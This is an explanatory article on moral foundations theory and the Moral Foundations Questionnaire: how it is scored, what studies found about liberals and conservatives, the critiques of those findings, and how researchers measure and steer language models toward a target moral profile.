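# The Moral Foundations Questionnaire, its revision, and steering language models toward a moral profile

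## Moral foundations, the first questionnaire and steering by a moral profile

Moral foundations theory is an account, from social psychology, of why people everywhere make moral judgments and why those judgments differ. According to the theory, all people share a small set of basic moral concerns, called foundations, such as care for the vulnerable and loyalty to one's group, but individuals and cultures give them different weight. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire measures those weights. Psychologists wrote it for people, but in recent years researchers have also given it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They first used it to find out what moral leanings a model's answers show, and later tried to steer the answers toward a pattern chosen in advance.

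### The theory

Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph proposed moral foundations theory in 2004. Until then, much of moral psychology had traced morality to a single source. Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern field, thought it was justice, and other psychologists have argued for harm. Haidt and Joseph searched anthropologists' and evolutionary theorists' accounts of what humans value for concerns that recur across cultures and already had an evolutionary explanation, and they found five.

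The theory rests on four claims, and Graham, Haidt and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Foundations Theory*, accept that the theory would have to be abandoned if psychologists disproved any of them. The claims are that people are born with a rough draft of a moral mind, that culture edits this draft as a child grows up, that judgments come from quick intuitions and reasoning mostly comes afterwards, and that there are several foundations because our ancestors faced several social problems.

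A moral intuition is a feeling of approval or disapproval that appears suddenly, with no awareness of having weighed evidence or worked through steps. For example, someone who hears that a man has betrayed his friends condemns him at once and gives reasons only when asked. Graham and colleagues think people do reason about right and wrong, but mostly to defend a judgment they have already made, much as a lawyer would.

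Moral foundations theorists compare the foundations to taste receptors to explain how a shared starting point can produce such different moralities. Human tongues have five kinds of taste receptor, and cuisines vary enormously even though they all have to please the same tongue. A girl in a traditional Hindu household who bows to elders and guests from early childhood develops a finely tuned sense of deference. A girl in a secular American household may never develop one, although both began with the same capacity.

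| Foundation | Problem our ancestors faced | What sets it off today | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | Protecting and raising children | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Individualizing |
| Fairness | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Individualizing |
| Loyalty | Forming cohesive coalitions | Sports teams, nations | Binding |
| Authority | Getting on within hierarchies | Bosses, respected professionals | Binding |
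| Purity | Avoiding infectious disease | Immigration, unconventional sexuality | Binding |

The grouping in the last column comes from Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2009), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations*. They argue that moral systems exist to restrain selfishness and commonly do so in two ways. A society can protect individuals directly through rights and laws, which relies mainly on care and fairness. It can also strengthen groups and institutions and bind people into roles and duties, which draws on loyalty, authority and purity. They warn against reading the two groups of foundations as simply left and right, because communist movements put the collective first and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty.

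The theory describes what people moralize, not whether they are right to do so. On the number of foundations, Graham and colleagues write: "There may be 74, or perhaps 122, or 27, or maybe only 5". They insist only that there is more than one, and they expect their list to change. Haidt had already suggested liberty as a sixth foundation in 2012.

The descriptive idea that a handful of scores can capture how one set of moral answers differs from another still applies to language models, though the claim that the foundations are innate does not, since a model has no evolutionary past.

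### The questionnaire

The standard form is the *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) by Graham, Haidt and Nosek, often called the MFQ-30 for its 30 scored items. Atari, Haidt and colleagues (2023) call it the MFQ-1, a clearer name, to distinguish it from the revision they introduce in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*.

The original Moral Foundations Questionnaire has two parts. In the first, respondents rate how relevant 15 considerations are when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One item is "Whether or not someone was cruel". In the second, they rate their agreement with 15 statements, such as "Compassion for those who are suffering is the most crucial virtue", from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Each foundation has six items, three in each part.

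Scoring is plain addition. Suppose a respondent answers the six care items like this:

| Care item, in brief | Part | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suffered emotionally | Relevance | 4 |
| Someone cared for a weak or vulnerable person | Relevance | 5 |
| Someone was cruel | Relevance | 4 |
| Compassion is the most crucial virtue | Agreement | 3 |
| Hurting a defenseless animal is among the worst acts | Agreement | 4 |
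| Killing a human being can never be right | Agreement | 2 |

The relevance answers add up to 13 and the agreement answers to 9, so the care score is 22 out of a possible 30. The answer of 2 in the last row means slight disagreement, but this person may be thinking of self-defense. That answer still puts the total three points lower than a 5 would, so a care score mixes the strength of a concern with opinions on particular questions.

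A score of 22 is above the average for politically moderate Americans on every foundation. The form lists their averages as 20.2 for care, 20.5 for fairness, 16.0 for loyalty, 16.5 for authority and 12.6 for purity. Each total is the sum of six items, so the average moderate gives a care item about 3.4, between "somewhat" and "very" relevant on the first scale, and a purity item about 2.1, close to "slightly" relevant. Liberals tend to score higher than moderates on care and fairness and lower on the other three, and conservatives tend to show the opposite pattern.

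Two further items check attention and do not count toward any score. One asks about whether someone was good at math, which nobody should consider morally relevant, and the other states that doing good is better than doing bad. Anyone who rates the first high or rejects the second is probably not reading carefully. In their 2009 study, which had an earlier set of relevance items, Graham and colleagues checked attention with a question about belief in astrology and dropped the 65 of 1,613 participants who rated it in the upper half of the scale.

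If moral judgment is a fast feeling, as the theory behind the questionnaire holds, then a person's considered rating of what is "relevant" to it is only indirect evidence. The psychologists conceded this in 2009, when they described relevance ratings as people's theories about their own judgment. The agreement items are more direct, since respondents judge a statement, but their answers are still slow and explicit.

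### Five scores as one point

A moral profile lists the five foundation scores in a fixed order (care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity). The average moderate American's profile is (20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5, 12.6). The five scores fix a point in a space with one axis per foundation, much as latitude and longitude fix a point on a map.

When profiles are treated as points, the difference between two of them is a distance, which can be measured in several ways. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), an early study that gave the questionnaire to general-purpose models, adds up the absolute gaps between scores on each foundation. Suppose the respondent with 22 on care scores 21, 14, 15 and 10 on the other four foundations. The gaps between this respondent and the average moderate are 1.8, 0.5, 2.0, 1.5 and 2.6, which add up to 8.4 points.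 The straight-line distance between them is about 4.1.

Both measures treat the axes as unrelated, and in people they are not. Someone who scores high on loyalty usually scores high on authority too. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, used its square:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

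In this formula x is the profile in question, μ is the group's average profile, and Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each score varies within the group and how each pair of scores varies together. With only two axes, and with the gaps z₁ and z₂ counted in standard deviations, it reduces to

d² = (z₁² + z₂² − 2r·z₁·z₂) / (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the two scores. Among the 1,282 Norwegians in their sample, loyalty and authority correlate at 0.67. A profile one standard deviation above the average on both therefore has a d² of about 1.2. A profile one standard deviation above on loyalty and one below on authority has a d² of about 6.1, five times as much, because few people combine the two in that way. The straight-line distance, on standardized scores, would be the same in both cases.

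### Steering a model toward a point

Steering a model means changing its behavior in a chosen direction, and steerability is how far its behavior can be changed that way. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, stress that any measurement has to start from the model's baseline, its profile before any intervention. If a model starts near the target, steering can move it only a little closer, so its final closeness to the target isn't evidence that the steering worked.

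Steering starts with a target, which can be any point in the space but is usually the average of some human group. Abdulhai and colleagues compared models with the averages of liberals, moderates and conservatives in American, Korean and anonymous online samples. Andersen and Dichas used the mean of their Norwegian sample. Their answers ran from 1 to 6, so their totals run from 6 to 36. Subtracting 6 converts these to a 0-to-30 scale and gives Norwegian averages of 20.7, 21.0, 15.6, 16.0 and 14.0, each within a point and a half of the average for moderate Americans.

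The simplest way to steer a model toward a moral profile is a persona prompt, which instructs it to answer as a certain kind of person. One prompt in the 2023 study read, in full, "You are politically liberal." The Norwegian version was longer. It described an adult citizen, raised in a Nordic welfare society, whose moral outlook is moderate and typical of the country, but it contained no scores and named no foundation.

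Activation steering changes a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) fed models short scenarios that each involve one foundation and recorded the activations at the end of each text. To get a vector that represents care, for example, they averaged the activations for the care scenarios, subtracted the average for a contrasting set, and scaled the result to length one. While the model answers a new question, the researcher adds a multiple of this vector to the activations at one layer to steer the model toward care, or subtracts it to steer the model away.

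The remaining method is fine-tuning, further training that permanently changes the model's weights. Miehling and colleagues regard fine-tuning and activation steering as generally stronger than prompting. Many users can do neither because they lack the computing power or access to the model's internals, so prompting is the most used method in practice.

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the model each questionnaire item 50 times, starting afresh each time, and kept the most common answer. Andersen and Dichas averaged the digits from 1 to 6, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each, so a model that puts 60% on 5 and 40% on 4 scores 4.6 on that item. The attention checks matter more for models than for people. Three of Andersen and Dichas's six models failed the checks when first tested, yet those three had profiles close to the human average, because flat or middling answers to every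 item produce totals near the middle of the scale.

Last, the researcher measures the gap that remains. With the Norwegian persona, d² fell from 3.65 to 2.05 for Gemma 4, a small model from Google, and from 6.26 to 2.37 for Alibaba's Qwen3-14B. The average d² between a group's members and the group's own mean equals the number of axes, 5 in this case, so Gemma 4 was nearer the Norwegian average than a typical Norwegian is, even before steering. The measurement is also sensitive to the order of the answer scale. Reversing it, with no persona, lowered Gemma 4's d² from 5.42 to 2.80, a bigger shift than the persona produced, so the two researchers averaged over both orders.

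A single distance from the target also combines two kinds of error, which Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) separate in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. They studied how well models rewrite text to a requested length or formality, but the same split applies to moral profiles. Suppose a model starts at 16 on loyalty and 13 on purity, and the target is 20 on loyalty with no change on purity. After steering, it scores 19 on loyalty and 16 on purity. They call the loyalty error, one point short of the four requested, miscalibration, and the unrequested three-point rise on purity a side effect.

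A questionnaire can show side effects of steering only along the axes it measures. The MFQ-1 has one axis for fairness, which includes an item on whether it is wrong that rich children inherit a lot while poor children inherit nothing, but none on whether people who contribute more should receive more. The 2023 revision, the MFQ-2, replaces that axis with two, equality and proportionality, for a total of six. A researcher who has defined "a conservative moral profile" as five MFQ-1 scores therefore has to decide how to convert the old fairness score before using the profile as a target on the MFQ-2.

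## How liberals and conservatives scored on the first questionnaire

The idea of a conservative moral profile that a language model could be steered toward comes largely from a 2009 paper by Graham and colleagues. They proposed that liberals base their morality mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives draw more evenly on all five foundations. They ran four studies, each with a different method, so that the result would not depend on how people describe their own moral thinking.

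### The four studies of 2009

In the first study, 1,613 adults registered at Project Implicit, a website where volunteers take psychological tests, answered only the relevance items. Of these, 902 described themselves as liberal, 366 as moderate and 264 as conservative; the rest did not answer the question about their politics. The psychologists kept obviously partisan topics such as gun rights out of the items because people who recognize a topic may answer the way their side is supposed to.

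Conservatives rated care and fairness as less relevant than liberals did, and loyalty, authority and purity as more relevant. After controlling for age, gender, income and education, being one standard deviation more conservative went with an average difference of 0.25 standard deviations, in either direction, in a foundation score. None of those four controls had an average effect above 0.09. The pattern looked the same among Americans, Britons and a mixed group from other countries. The differences were of degree, since people across the political spectrum rated care and fairness as very relevant, and liberals on average did not rate loyalty, authority and purity as "never relevant".

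The second study added moral judgments to the abstract ratings. A new sample of 2,212 Americans rated the relevance items again, along with 20 statements, such as that a soldier should obey orders he disagrees with or that chastity is still an important virtue for teenagers. They also took a test of how strongly they associate themselves with liberal or conservative politicians. This indirect measure of politics gave the same pattern as the political labels they chose for themselves.

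In the third study, visitors to YourMorals.org, the theorists' own research site, imagined secretly doing various unpleasant things and chose how much money they would need to do each one. The acts included kicking a dog in the head, throwing out a box of ballots and renouncing their citizenship. The eight options ranged from no payment ("I'd do it for free") to never for any amount. Of the 8,193 participants, 6,619 placed themselves on the liberal–conservative scale.

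Graham and colleagues showed each political group's average scores only as lines on charts, so the figures below are standardized effects instead. A positive number means conservatives scored higher.

| Foundation | Relevance ratings (study 2) | Agreement with statements (study 2) | Price of a violation (study 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.27 | −0.32 | +0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.36 | −0.43 | +0.07 |
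| Loyalty | +0.11 | +0.67 | +0.42 |
| Authority | +0.39 | +0.62 | +0.31 |
| Purity | +0.38 | +0.57 | +0.11 |

The rows for the binding foundations agree with the theory in every column, but care and fairness change sign in the last one. When participants were asked how much money they would need to break a moral rule, conservatives asked for very slightly more than liberals on those two foundations as well. Graham and colleagues suspect that conservatives are more reluctant to trade off any moral rule, and that this raised all five of their scores. That may be right, but they offered the explanation after seeing the result. The result also means that the liberal lead on care and fairness depends on how the question is asked. The 1,034 libertarians in the sample asked for the least money on every foundation, and their profile was closer to the liberals' than to the conservatives'.

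The fourth study compared sermons instead of questionnaire answers. The psychologists took 69 sermons from Unitarian churches, which they treated as liberal, and 34 from Southern Baptist churches, and counted words from a list of 295 that they had sorted by foundation. Care words made up 0.44% of the Unitarian text and 0.26% of the Baptist text, and authority words made up 0.46% and 0.98%. Contrary to expectation, loyalty words were more common in the Unitarian text, at 0.52% compared with 0.22%. Raters who did not know the source of each passage then read 3,281 uses of the most influential words in context. They found that the Unitarians often used words like "group" and "individual" without endorsing loyalty to the group, or even to oppose it. On a scale from −1 (rejects the foundation) to 1 (supports it), the Baptists averaged 0.44 on loyalty and the Unitarians 0.26.

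None of the samples was representative. Everyone in the first three studies had volunteered online, and Graham and colleagues warned against treating their averages and slopes as estimates for Americans in general. They also acknowledged that conservatives may care more than liberals about some kinds of fairness.

### Later tests

Kivikangas, Fernández-Castilla and colleagues (2021), in *Moral foundations and political orientation*, pooled 89 samples of people who had filled in the questionnaire and placed themselves politically. Independent samples supplied 33,804 people, and YourMorals.org supplied the other 192,870, about 85% of the total. The basic pattern held, but the effects in the YourMorals.org data looked inflated compared with those in the independent samples, partly because visitors to the site are more interested in politics. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social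 Psychology, Kivikangas wrote that the gap between liberals and conservatives is smaller than psychologists had thought. Among Black and Hispanic respondents who were not invested in politics, liberals and conservatives did not differ.

The gaps between liberals and conservatives also depended on how the political question was worded. The gap on care was larger when the question ran from left to right, and the gap on purity was larger when it ran from liberal to conservative. In a second meta-analysis, *Moral foundations, political identity and culture outside the USA*, Castilla-Estévez (2026) recounts that the gaps were wider in the United States and New Zealand than in the European samples.

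That one excludes the United States and covers 96,851 people from 89 countries plus Hong Kong and Taiwan. Castilla-Estévez describes its results as quite similar in size to the 2021 ones. The first column of figures below gives the correlation between each foundation and conservative (or right-wing) identity. The second gives the estimated shift in that correlation when researchers used the full 30-item questionnaire instead of another instrument, and the third gives the shift when the sample came from YourMorals.org. A dash means that the chosen model included no shift.

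| Foundation | Correlation with conservatism | Shift with the 30-item form | Shift with YourMorals.org |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | −0.15 | – | −0.06 |
| Fairness | −0.24 | −0.11 | – |
| Loyalty | +0.28 | +0.12 | +0.12 |
| Authority | +0.39 | +0.17 | +0.17 |
| Purity | +0.36 | +0.20 | +0.14 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so political identity accounts for about 15% of the variation in authority scores and only about 2% of the variation in care scores. The scores of most liberals and most conservatives therefore overlap, and a person's care score is a very poor guide to their politics. The correlations also differed between samples by far more than chance would produce. They were stronger in countries with individualistic values, weaker in countries with traditional values, and smaller in samples where the average respondent was more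 conservative.

*Many labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 published findings under protocols that other researchers had reviewed in advance. Atari and colleagues count the liberal–conservative difference among the findings that replicated. Klein and colleagues saw little variation between Western and less Western samples across the 28 findings together, but the two meta-analyses, which include many more samples, suggest that the liberal–conservative difference does vary between them.

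### What "all five" can mean

The pattern keeps turning up, though whether it reflects morality or something else, such as attitudes to power, is disputed. Psychologists usually summarize it as conservatives using all five foundations, but they have meant different things by that.

Haidt and Graham (2007) wrote in *When morality opposes justice* that, as a first approximation, justice makes up half of the moral world for liberals and one fifth for conservatives. In *Warning Bell*, Graham, Englander and colleagues (2012) described liberals as generally not endorsing the binding foundations and conservatives as endorsing all five foundations, which sounds more like a threshold than a share. Atari and Haidt discuss the six foundations of the MFQ-2 in the UK World Values Survey's *Moral foundations theory and its implications for the World Values Survey community*. They say that conservatives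 consider all six important and rate loyalty, authority and purity substantially higher than leftists do.

The invented scores below, on the usual scale of 0 to 30, are for one liberal and three conservatives. Each conservative could be said to use all five foundations more than the liberal does.

| Profile | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | 23 | 24 | 13 | 13 | 9 | 82 |
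| Conservative, higher total | 25 | 26 | 15 | 15 | 11 | 92 |
| Conservative, flatter shape | 17 | 18 | 16 | 16 | 15 | 82 |
| Conservative, higher binding scores alone | 23 | 24 | 18 | 19 | 16 | 100 |

The conservative with the higher total scores two points higher than the liberal on every foundation, so their priorities are the same. This conservative may have stronger moral convictions or may just tend to choose high numbers. The conservative with the flatter profile has no more moral concern overall than the liberal but spreads it more evenly across the foundations, and so cares much less about suffering and unfairness. The last conservative cares as much as the liberal about suffering and unfairness and has further moral concerns.

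These differences are large enough to matter for steering. In straight-line distance, the flatter conservative profile is 11.2 points from the liberal one, and the conservative profile with only higher binding scores is 10.5 points from it, but the two conservative profiles are 9.3 points from each other. A model that matched one conservative profile exactly would therefore miss the other by nearly as much as a model that still had the liberal profile.

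Which of the three profiles best fits the data depends on the instrument. On the questionnaire items, conservatives scored lower than liberals on care and fairness and higher on the three binding foundations, so their profile was flatter. Their total was also higher, because the gaps on the three binding foundations were larger than those on the other two. In the study with the payments, conservatives resembled the profile in which only the binding scores are higher.

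We can roughly estimate the flattening by starting with the average moderate American's profile, (20.2, 20.5, 16.0, 16.5, 12.6), assuming a standard deviation of five points on every scale, and applying the correlations from outside the United States. Someone one standard deviation to the left of the average then scores about (21.0, 21.7, 14.6, 14.6, 10.8), and someone one standard deviation to the right scores about (19.4, 19.3, 17.4, 18.4, 14.4). The right-leaning person's profile is clearly flatter and its total is about six points higher, but purity is still five points below care. In the 2009 charts, mainly the strong conservatives weighted the two groups of foundations about equally.

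Describing a moral profile in halves and fifths does not fit the questionnaire. Fairness makes up 29% of the hypothetical liberal's total, and it could reach half only if its score were at least as high as the other four foundations' scores combined.

Pedro Costa and Paulo Moreira, who work in Portugal, argue that the relative importance of the foundations is more informative than their absolute strength, because moral values compete in real life, as when a person has to choose between keeping a tradition and treating someone fairly. PsyPost's *Researchers uncover different hierarchies of moral concern among liberals and conservatives* describes their work. One simple way to measure relative importance is to subtract each person's own average from their five scores. This makes the conservative with the higher total identical to the liberal, which is appropriate if the extra points come only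 from a habit of circling high numbers, but not if they come from conviction.

### Faults in the questionnaire

The comparison so far takes the five scores at face value, but psychologists have found several problems with them. These problems don't all bias the left–right gap in the same direction.

One weakness of the questionnaire is low internal consistency: answers to the items on a scale are not as closely correlated as they should be if the items all measure the same thing. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, where 1 is perfect and 0.70 is the conventional minimum. In the first 2009 study, alpha was 0.70 for purity and only 0.39 for authority. In the second, it was 0.24 for the loyalty agreement statements. The 30-item version has more items per scale, but Atari and colleagues report that it also falls short of 0.70, especially in more diverse samples.

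Random noise in a score weakens its observed correlation with other measures. As a rule of thumb, the observed correlation is the true one multiplied by the square root of alpha. If politics had a true correlation of 0.50 with both authority and purity, the scales in the first study would show about 0.31 for authority and 0.42 for purity. Low consistency therefore makes the gap between liberals and conservatives look smaller, and by different amounts on different foundations, which distorts the shape of a profile as well as its size. The 2009 effects come from a statistical model that corrects for this. A researcher who simply added up the answers, as people who use the questionnaire normally do, would get something like 0.33 for loyalty instead of 0.67.

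It is also doubtful that there are five separate things to measure. Graham and colleagues compared a model with five correlated factors to models with one, two or three, and the five-factor model fit best on every dataset. Independent researchers have since repeated the result, but Atari and colleagues note that in all these studies the model's fit was substantially below the conventional thresholds. Harper and Rhodes (2021), in *Reanalysing the factor structure of the moral foundations questionnaire*, grouped the items according to how British voters answered them and found three factors instead of five. Voters of different parties still differed on all three, as did the two sides of the Brexit referendum. So the political gap remains, but it may not consist of five separate differences. If the loyalty and authority items largely measure one thing, the gaps on loyalty and authority are the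 same finding counted twice.

Part of the poor fit comes from the format. Some people give high relevance ratings or agree with most statements, whatever the foundation. *Measuring morality* (2023), which used data from 464,229 respondents in five samples, found that a model accounting for the two kinds of item fit far better and gave different correlations between the foundations and various attitudes. A gap between liberals and conservatives calculated from plain totals therefore includes some difference in how people respond to each format, which could widen or narrow the gap.

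Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. They require measurement invariance, which means that the same answer reflects the same level of concern in both places. Atari and colleagues cite a test of the 20-item short form among students in 27 countries that did not find it. In each of the first nine countries, the five-factor model produced a correlation above 1 between two of the foundations. Such a value is impossible and usually means that the model has more factors than the answers support. A study of 30 societies, whose title calls the five-factor model "stable across WEIRD and non-WEIRD cultures" (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), did find five factors, but it also found that items related to their foundations differently in Western and non-Western samples.

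This matters less for the gap between liberals and conservatives within a single country, as long as both groups read the items the same way, but it is a serious problem for any claim that the gap is larger in one country than in another, including some of the variation that the meta-analyses found. It also means that an American conservative average is not a safe target for a model meant to answer as a conservative Moroccan.

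For one of the six purity items on the 30-item form, respondents rate how relevant it is whether someone acted in a way that God would approve of. A devout respondent who answers 5 and an atheist who answers 0 differ by more on this item than the 3.6 points of purity that separated the left-leaning and right-leaning respondents in the calculation above. Davis and colleagues (2017), cited by Castilla-Estévez, found that the scale works differently for religious and non-religious people. Where conservatives are more religious than liberals, the item widens the purity gap between them, so part of that gap reflects belief in God rather than concern with purity.

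References to God can't fully explain the purity gap, because the gap also appeared with the 2009 items, which did not mention God, though one was about whether the government should help people avoid sin. In the study with the payments, the effect of politics on purity was only 0.11 after the psychologists controlled for religious attendance. That study used different items, so the comparison is imperfect. But in Castilla-Estévez's figures, too, using the 30-item form widens the gap between liberals and conservatives most on purity.

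## Objections to the liberal–conservative difference, and the replies

A better questionnaire could fix most of the faults described so far. Other critics accept that liberals and conservatives answer the items differently, but they dispute what the difference means or doubt that it would hold with different wording or respondents. Some of their arguments would change the average conservative score and any target based on it, while others would not change any scores.

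### Morality or authoritarianism

The political psychologist John Jost and his colleagues have long argued that people adopt conservatism partly because it reduces fear and uncertainty and justifies inequality. On this view, high scores on loyalty, authority and purity reflect two attitudes that psychologists were familiar with before the questionnaire existed, rather than extra moral concerns. The first, right-wing authoritarianism, is a readiness to submit to established authorities, follow convention and punish people who do not. The second, social dominance orientation, is a preference for a society in which some groups stand above others.

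Jost and fellow critics supported this objection with a statistical test. Authoritarianism accounted for conservatives' higher scores on the binding foundations, and a weaker preference for group dominance accounted for liberals' higher scores on care and fairness. People with high binding scores also tended to be more hostile to other groups and more willing to support discrimination. The critics concluded that psychologists may be giving the binding concerns undeserved legitimacy by calling them moral.

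"Accounted for" has a technical meaning here. Suppose conservatism correlates at 0.39 with authority scores, which is the figure from outside the United States, and suppose (these two numbers are invented) that it correlates at 0.55 with authoritarianism, which in turn correlates at 0.60 with authority scores. With authoritarianism held constant, the effect of conservatism is

(0.39 − 0.55 × 0.60) / (1 − 0.55²) ≈ 0.09

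Most of the original 0.39 is gone, and a researcher would say that authoritarianism mediates the difference. But the result would be the same if the two scales measured nearly the same thing. One authority item on the questionnaire is that all children need to learn respect for authority, and authoritarianism scales also include items about obedience. Controlling for authoritarianism may simply subtract the authority score from itself.

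The critics and the theorists agree about the correlations. *Mapping the Connections Between Politics and Morality* (2013) links the individualizing foundations to attitudes about equality, and the binding foundations to authoritarianism and the belief that the world is dangerous. In validating the questionnaire, the theorists had already found that authority scores rise with right-wing authoritarianism and that fairness scores fall with social dominance. They took this as a sign that the scales worked.

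The two sides disagree about what counts as moral. Haidt and Graham answered that if morality means only harm, rights and justice, then conservative opposition to social justice programs looks immoral by definition, and psychologists have to look for a non-moral cause. They pointed out that anthropologists find most societies moralize much more than that. *Moral "foundations" as the product of motivated social cognition*, written from Jost's side, recounts that Haidt and Graham accused his approach of encouraging "self-righteousness and contempt". It also reports that binding scores were associated with a need to reduce uncertainty and threat, while care and fairness scores were associated with empathy.

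Evidence about motives cannot settle the matter, though, because a person may come to value loyalty out of fear of the world and still sincerely feel that betrayal is wrong. It is more informative to ask people whether their positions feel moral to them, and *Values in Context* (2024), a recent critique, does roughly this. Across four political issues, it relates foundation scores to moral conviction, meaning how far a person sees their attitude on an issue as a matter of morality. The foundations seem better at predicting which side people take than whether they regard the issue as moral, and the differences between left and right varied from issue to issue. Some foundations, such as authority, may therefore reflect convention, meaning rules that hold only because people have settled on them, like which side of the road to drive on. This supports the critics, at least on authority.

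### The group morality of liberals

Ronnie Janoff-Bulman and Nate Carnes make nearly the opposite objection. They accept that group concerns count as moral, but think moral foundations theory includes only the conservative kind.

*Surveying the Moral Landscape* (Janoff-Bulman and Carnes, 2013) proposes a model with six cells. A moral motive can concern oneself, another person or the group, and it can aim to prevent something bad or to bring about something good. For the group, the motive to prevent harm is social order, which emphasizes solidarity and conformity, and the motive to bring about good is social justice, a shared responsibility for everyone's welfare. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire covers social order fairly well with its binding scales, but a liberal who feels that a community owes its poorest members a decent life can express this only through the care and fairness scales,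 which the theory classes as concerns about individuals.

Janoff-Bulman and Carnes (2016) tested the idea in two studies, reported in *Social Justice and Social Order*. Liberals and conservatives did not differ on motives concerning oneself or another person. They differed on group motives, where liberals endorsed social justice and conservatives endorsed social order. Libertarians endorsed neither, making them the only group without a binding morality. This fits the study with payments, in which libertarians asked for the least money.

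The theorists have largely accepted this objection. Atari and colleagues, who include Haidt and Graham, write that scholars "rightly criticized" the theory for leaving out equality and ignoring systemic inequalities. They also concede that it did not account for people who want to reduce inequality at their own group's expense. Their revised questionnaire has an equality scale, which answers half of the objection. The scale can measure how much someone cares about equal outcomes, but it does not test Janoff-Bulman and Carnes's further claim that this concern holds liberal groups together as loyalty and authority hold conservative ones together.

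### Whose authority, and which group

An item about respecting authority doesn't specify which authority, so respondents have to picture one. Frimer, Gaucher and Schaefer (2014), in *Political Conservatives' Affinity for Obedience to Authority Is Loyal, Not Blind*, suspected that most people picture a conservative one. When Jeremy Frimer asked participants to list authority figures and guess their politics, the lists leaned right. According to Live Science's *Liberals Don't Hate Authority After All*, conservatives were most positive about the military and the police, and liberals about environmentalists and civil rights activists. When the figure demanding obedience was a liberal, liberals favored obedience more than conservatives did. When the figure had no political leaning, the two sides felt much the same.

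If this held for every foundation, the whole difference might come from which political side people are on. Voelkel and Brandt (2018), in *The Effect of Ideological Identification on the Endorsement of Moral Values*, tested this with predictions registered in advance. They gave each of 542 Americans one of four versions of the questionnaire: the original, or one that named liberals, conservatives or middle-class people in every item. In the liberal version, for instance, the statement that justice is the most important requirement for a society was about justice for people who are liberal. A purely moral difference should be the same in all four versions, whereas one that comes only from taking sides should vanish when the items name the middle class and reverse when they name the other side.

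Each figure below is a slope, the number of points per item that the score rises for each step to the right on a seven-step political scale. An asterisk marks a slope too small to distinguish from zero.

| Foundation | Original items | Middle-class people | Conservatives | Liberals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.04* | −0.23 |
| Loyalty | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.26 | −0.10 |
| Authority | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.32 | −0.06* |
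| Purity | +0.34 | +0.26 | +0.30 | +0.05* |

On care, the slope was −0.06 and did not depend on the version.

Neither prediction held. When the items named middle-class people, conservatives still scored higher on all three binding foundations, so the gap can't be only about whose side the items name. But when the items named liberals, the gap disappeared on authority and purity and reversed on loyalty. On the usual scale of 0 to 30, the original items put a person two steps left of center and a person two steps right about 6.5 points apart on authority. Naming the middle class shrank that gap to about 3.8 points, though the sample was too small to rule out chance as the cause of the drop. Naming liberals put the right-leaning person about 1.4 points lower, a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero.

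Some of the reworded items read oddly, and Voelkel and Brandt worried that the loyalty items might measure how much people like a group instead of how much they value loyalty. In a second experiment, 416 people judged short scenes of wrongdoing, such as a student calling a professor a fool, with the professor described as liberal, as conservative or without any mention of politics. When the scenes didn't mention politics, the binding gap appeared again, at 0.26 for loyalty, 0.16 for authority and 0.23 for purity, but the liberal lead on care and fairness did not. Conservatives judged the harmful acts no less wrong than liberals did, and the unfair acts very slightly more wrong. Conservatives condemned harm more than liberals did when the scenes involved conservatives, and less when the scenes involved liberals.

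The finding that conservatives score lower on care and fairness now looks less certain than the finding that they score higher on the binding foundations. The difference in care and fairness had already disappeared in the study with payments, and it disappears again here under a different method.

Talaifar and Swann (2019), in *Deep Alignment with Country Shrinks the Moral Gap Between Conservatives and Liberals*, measured identity fusion, a visceral sense of being one with a group, by asking people how far they agreed with statements such as "I am one with the United States." They pooled three studies in which 919 Americans also completed the 30-item questionnaire. When scores are converted to the 0-to-30 scale, conservatives averaged 18.3 per binding foundation. Liberals who were strongly fused with the country averaged 20.3, and strongly fused conservatives 20.4. Politics alone explained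 21% of the variation in binding scores, and politics and fusion together explained 39%.

That result is striking, but only 39 people in the pooled sample were strongly fused liberals, and Talaifar and Swann chose that comparison after the main analysis. The measures of fusion and loyalty also overlap somewhat, since one loyalty item asks whether a person's action showed love for their country, though Talaifar and Swann say that separate analyses of each foundation support the same conclusion. The design does not show whether fusion with a country strengthens a person's binding concerns or whether people who already have those concerns are quicker to fuse with it. Conservatives still scored higher than liberals overall, which is the usual finding.

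Stewart and Morris (2021), in *Moving Morality Beyond the In-Group*, also varied the group, using items about either the respondent's own groups or outsiders. Over three studies, liberals scored higher on care and fairness when the items concerned outsiders, and conservatives scored higher on the binding foundations when the items concerned their own groups. Liberals and conservatives still differed, but the foundations on which they differed depended on the wording.

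Haidt, one of the theorists, has accepted part of this criticism. In 2015 he co-wrote "Liberals Condemn Sacrilege Too" with Frimer, about the desecration of a mountain, Cerro Torre. Voelkel and Brandt go further and propose rewriting the questionnaire. They suggest asking people about the group they like least, because wanting fairness for one's friends shows little virtue. They also suggest asking every item about many groups, but with ten groups that would take 300 items.

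### Harm as the only concern

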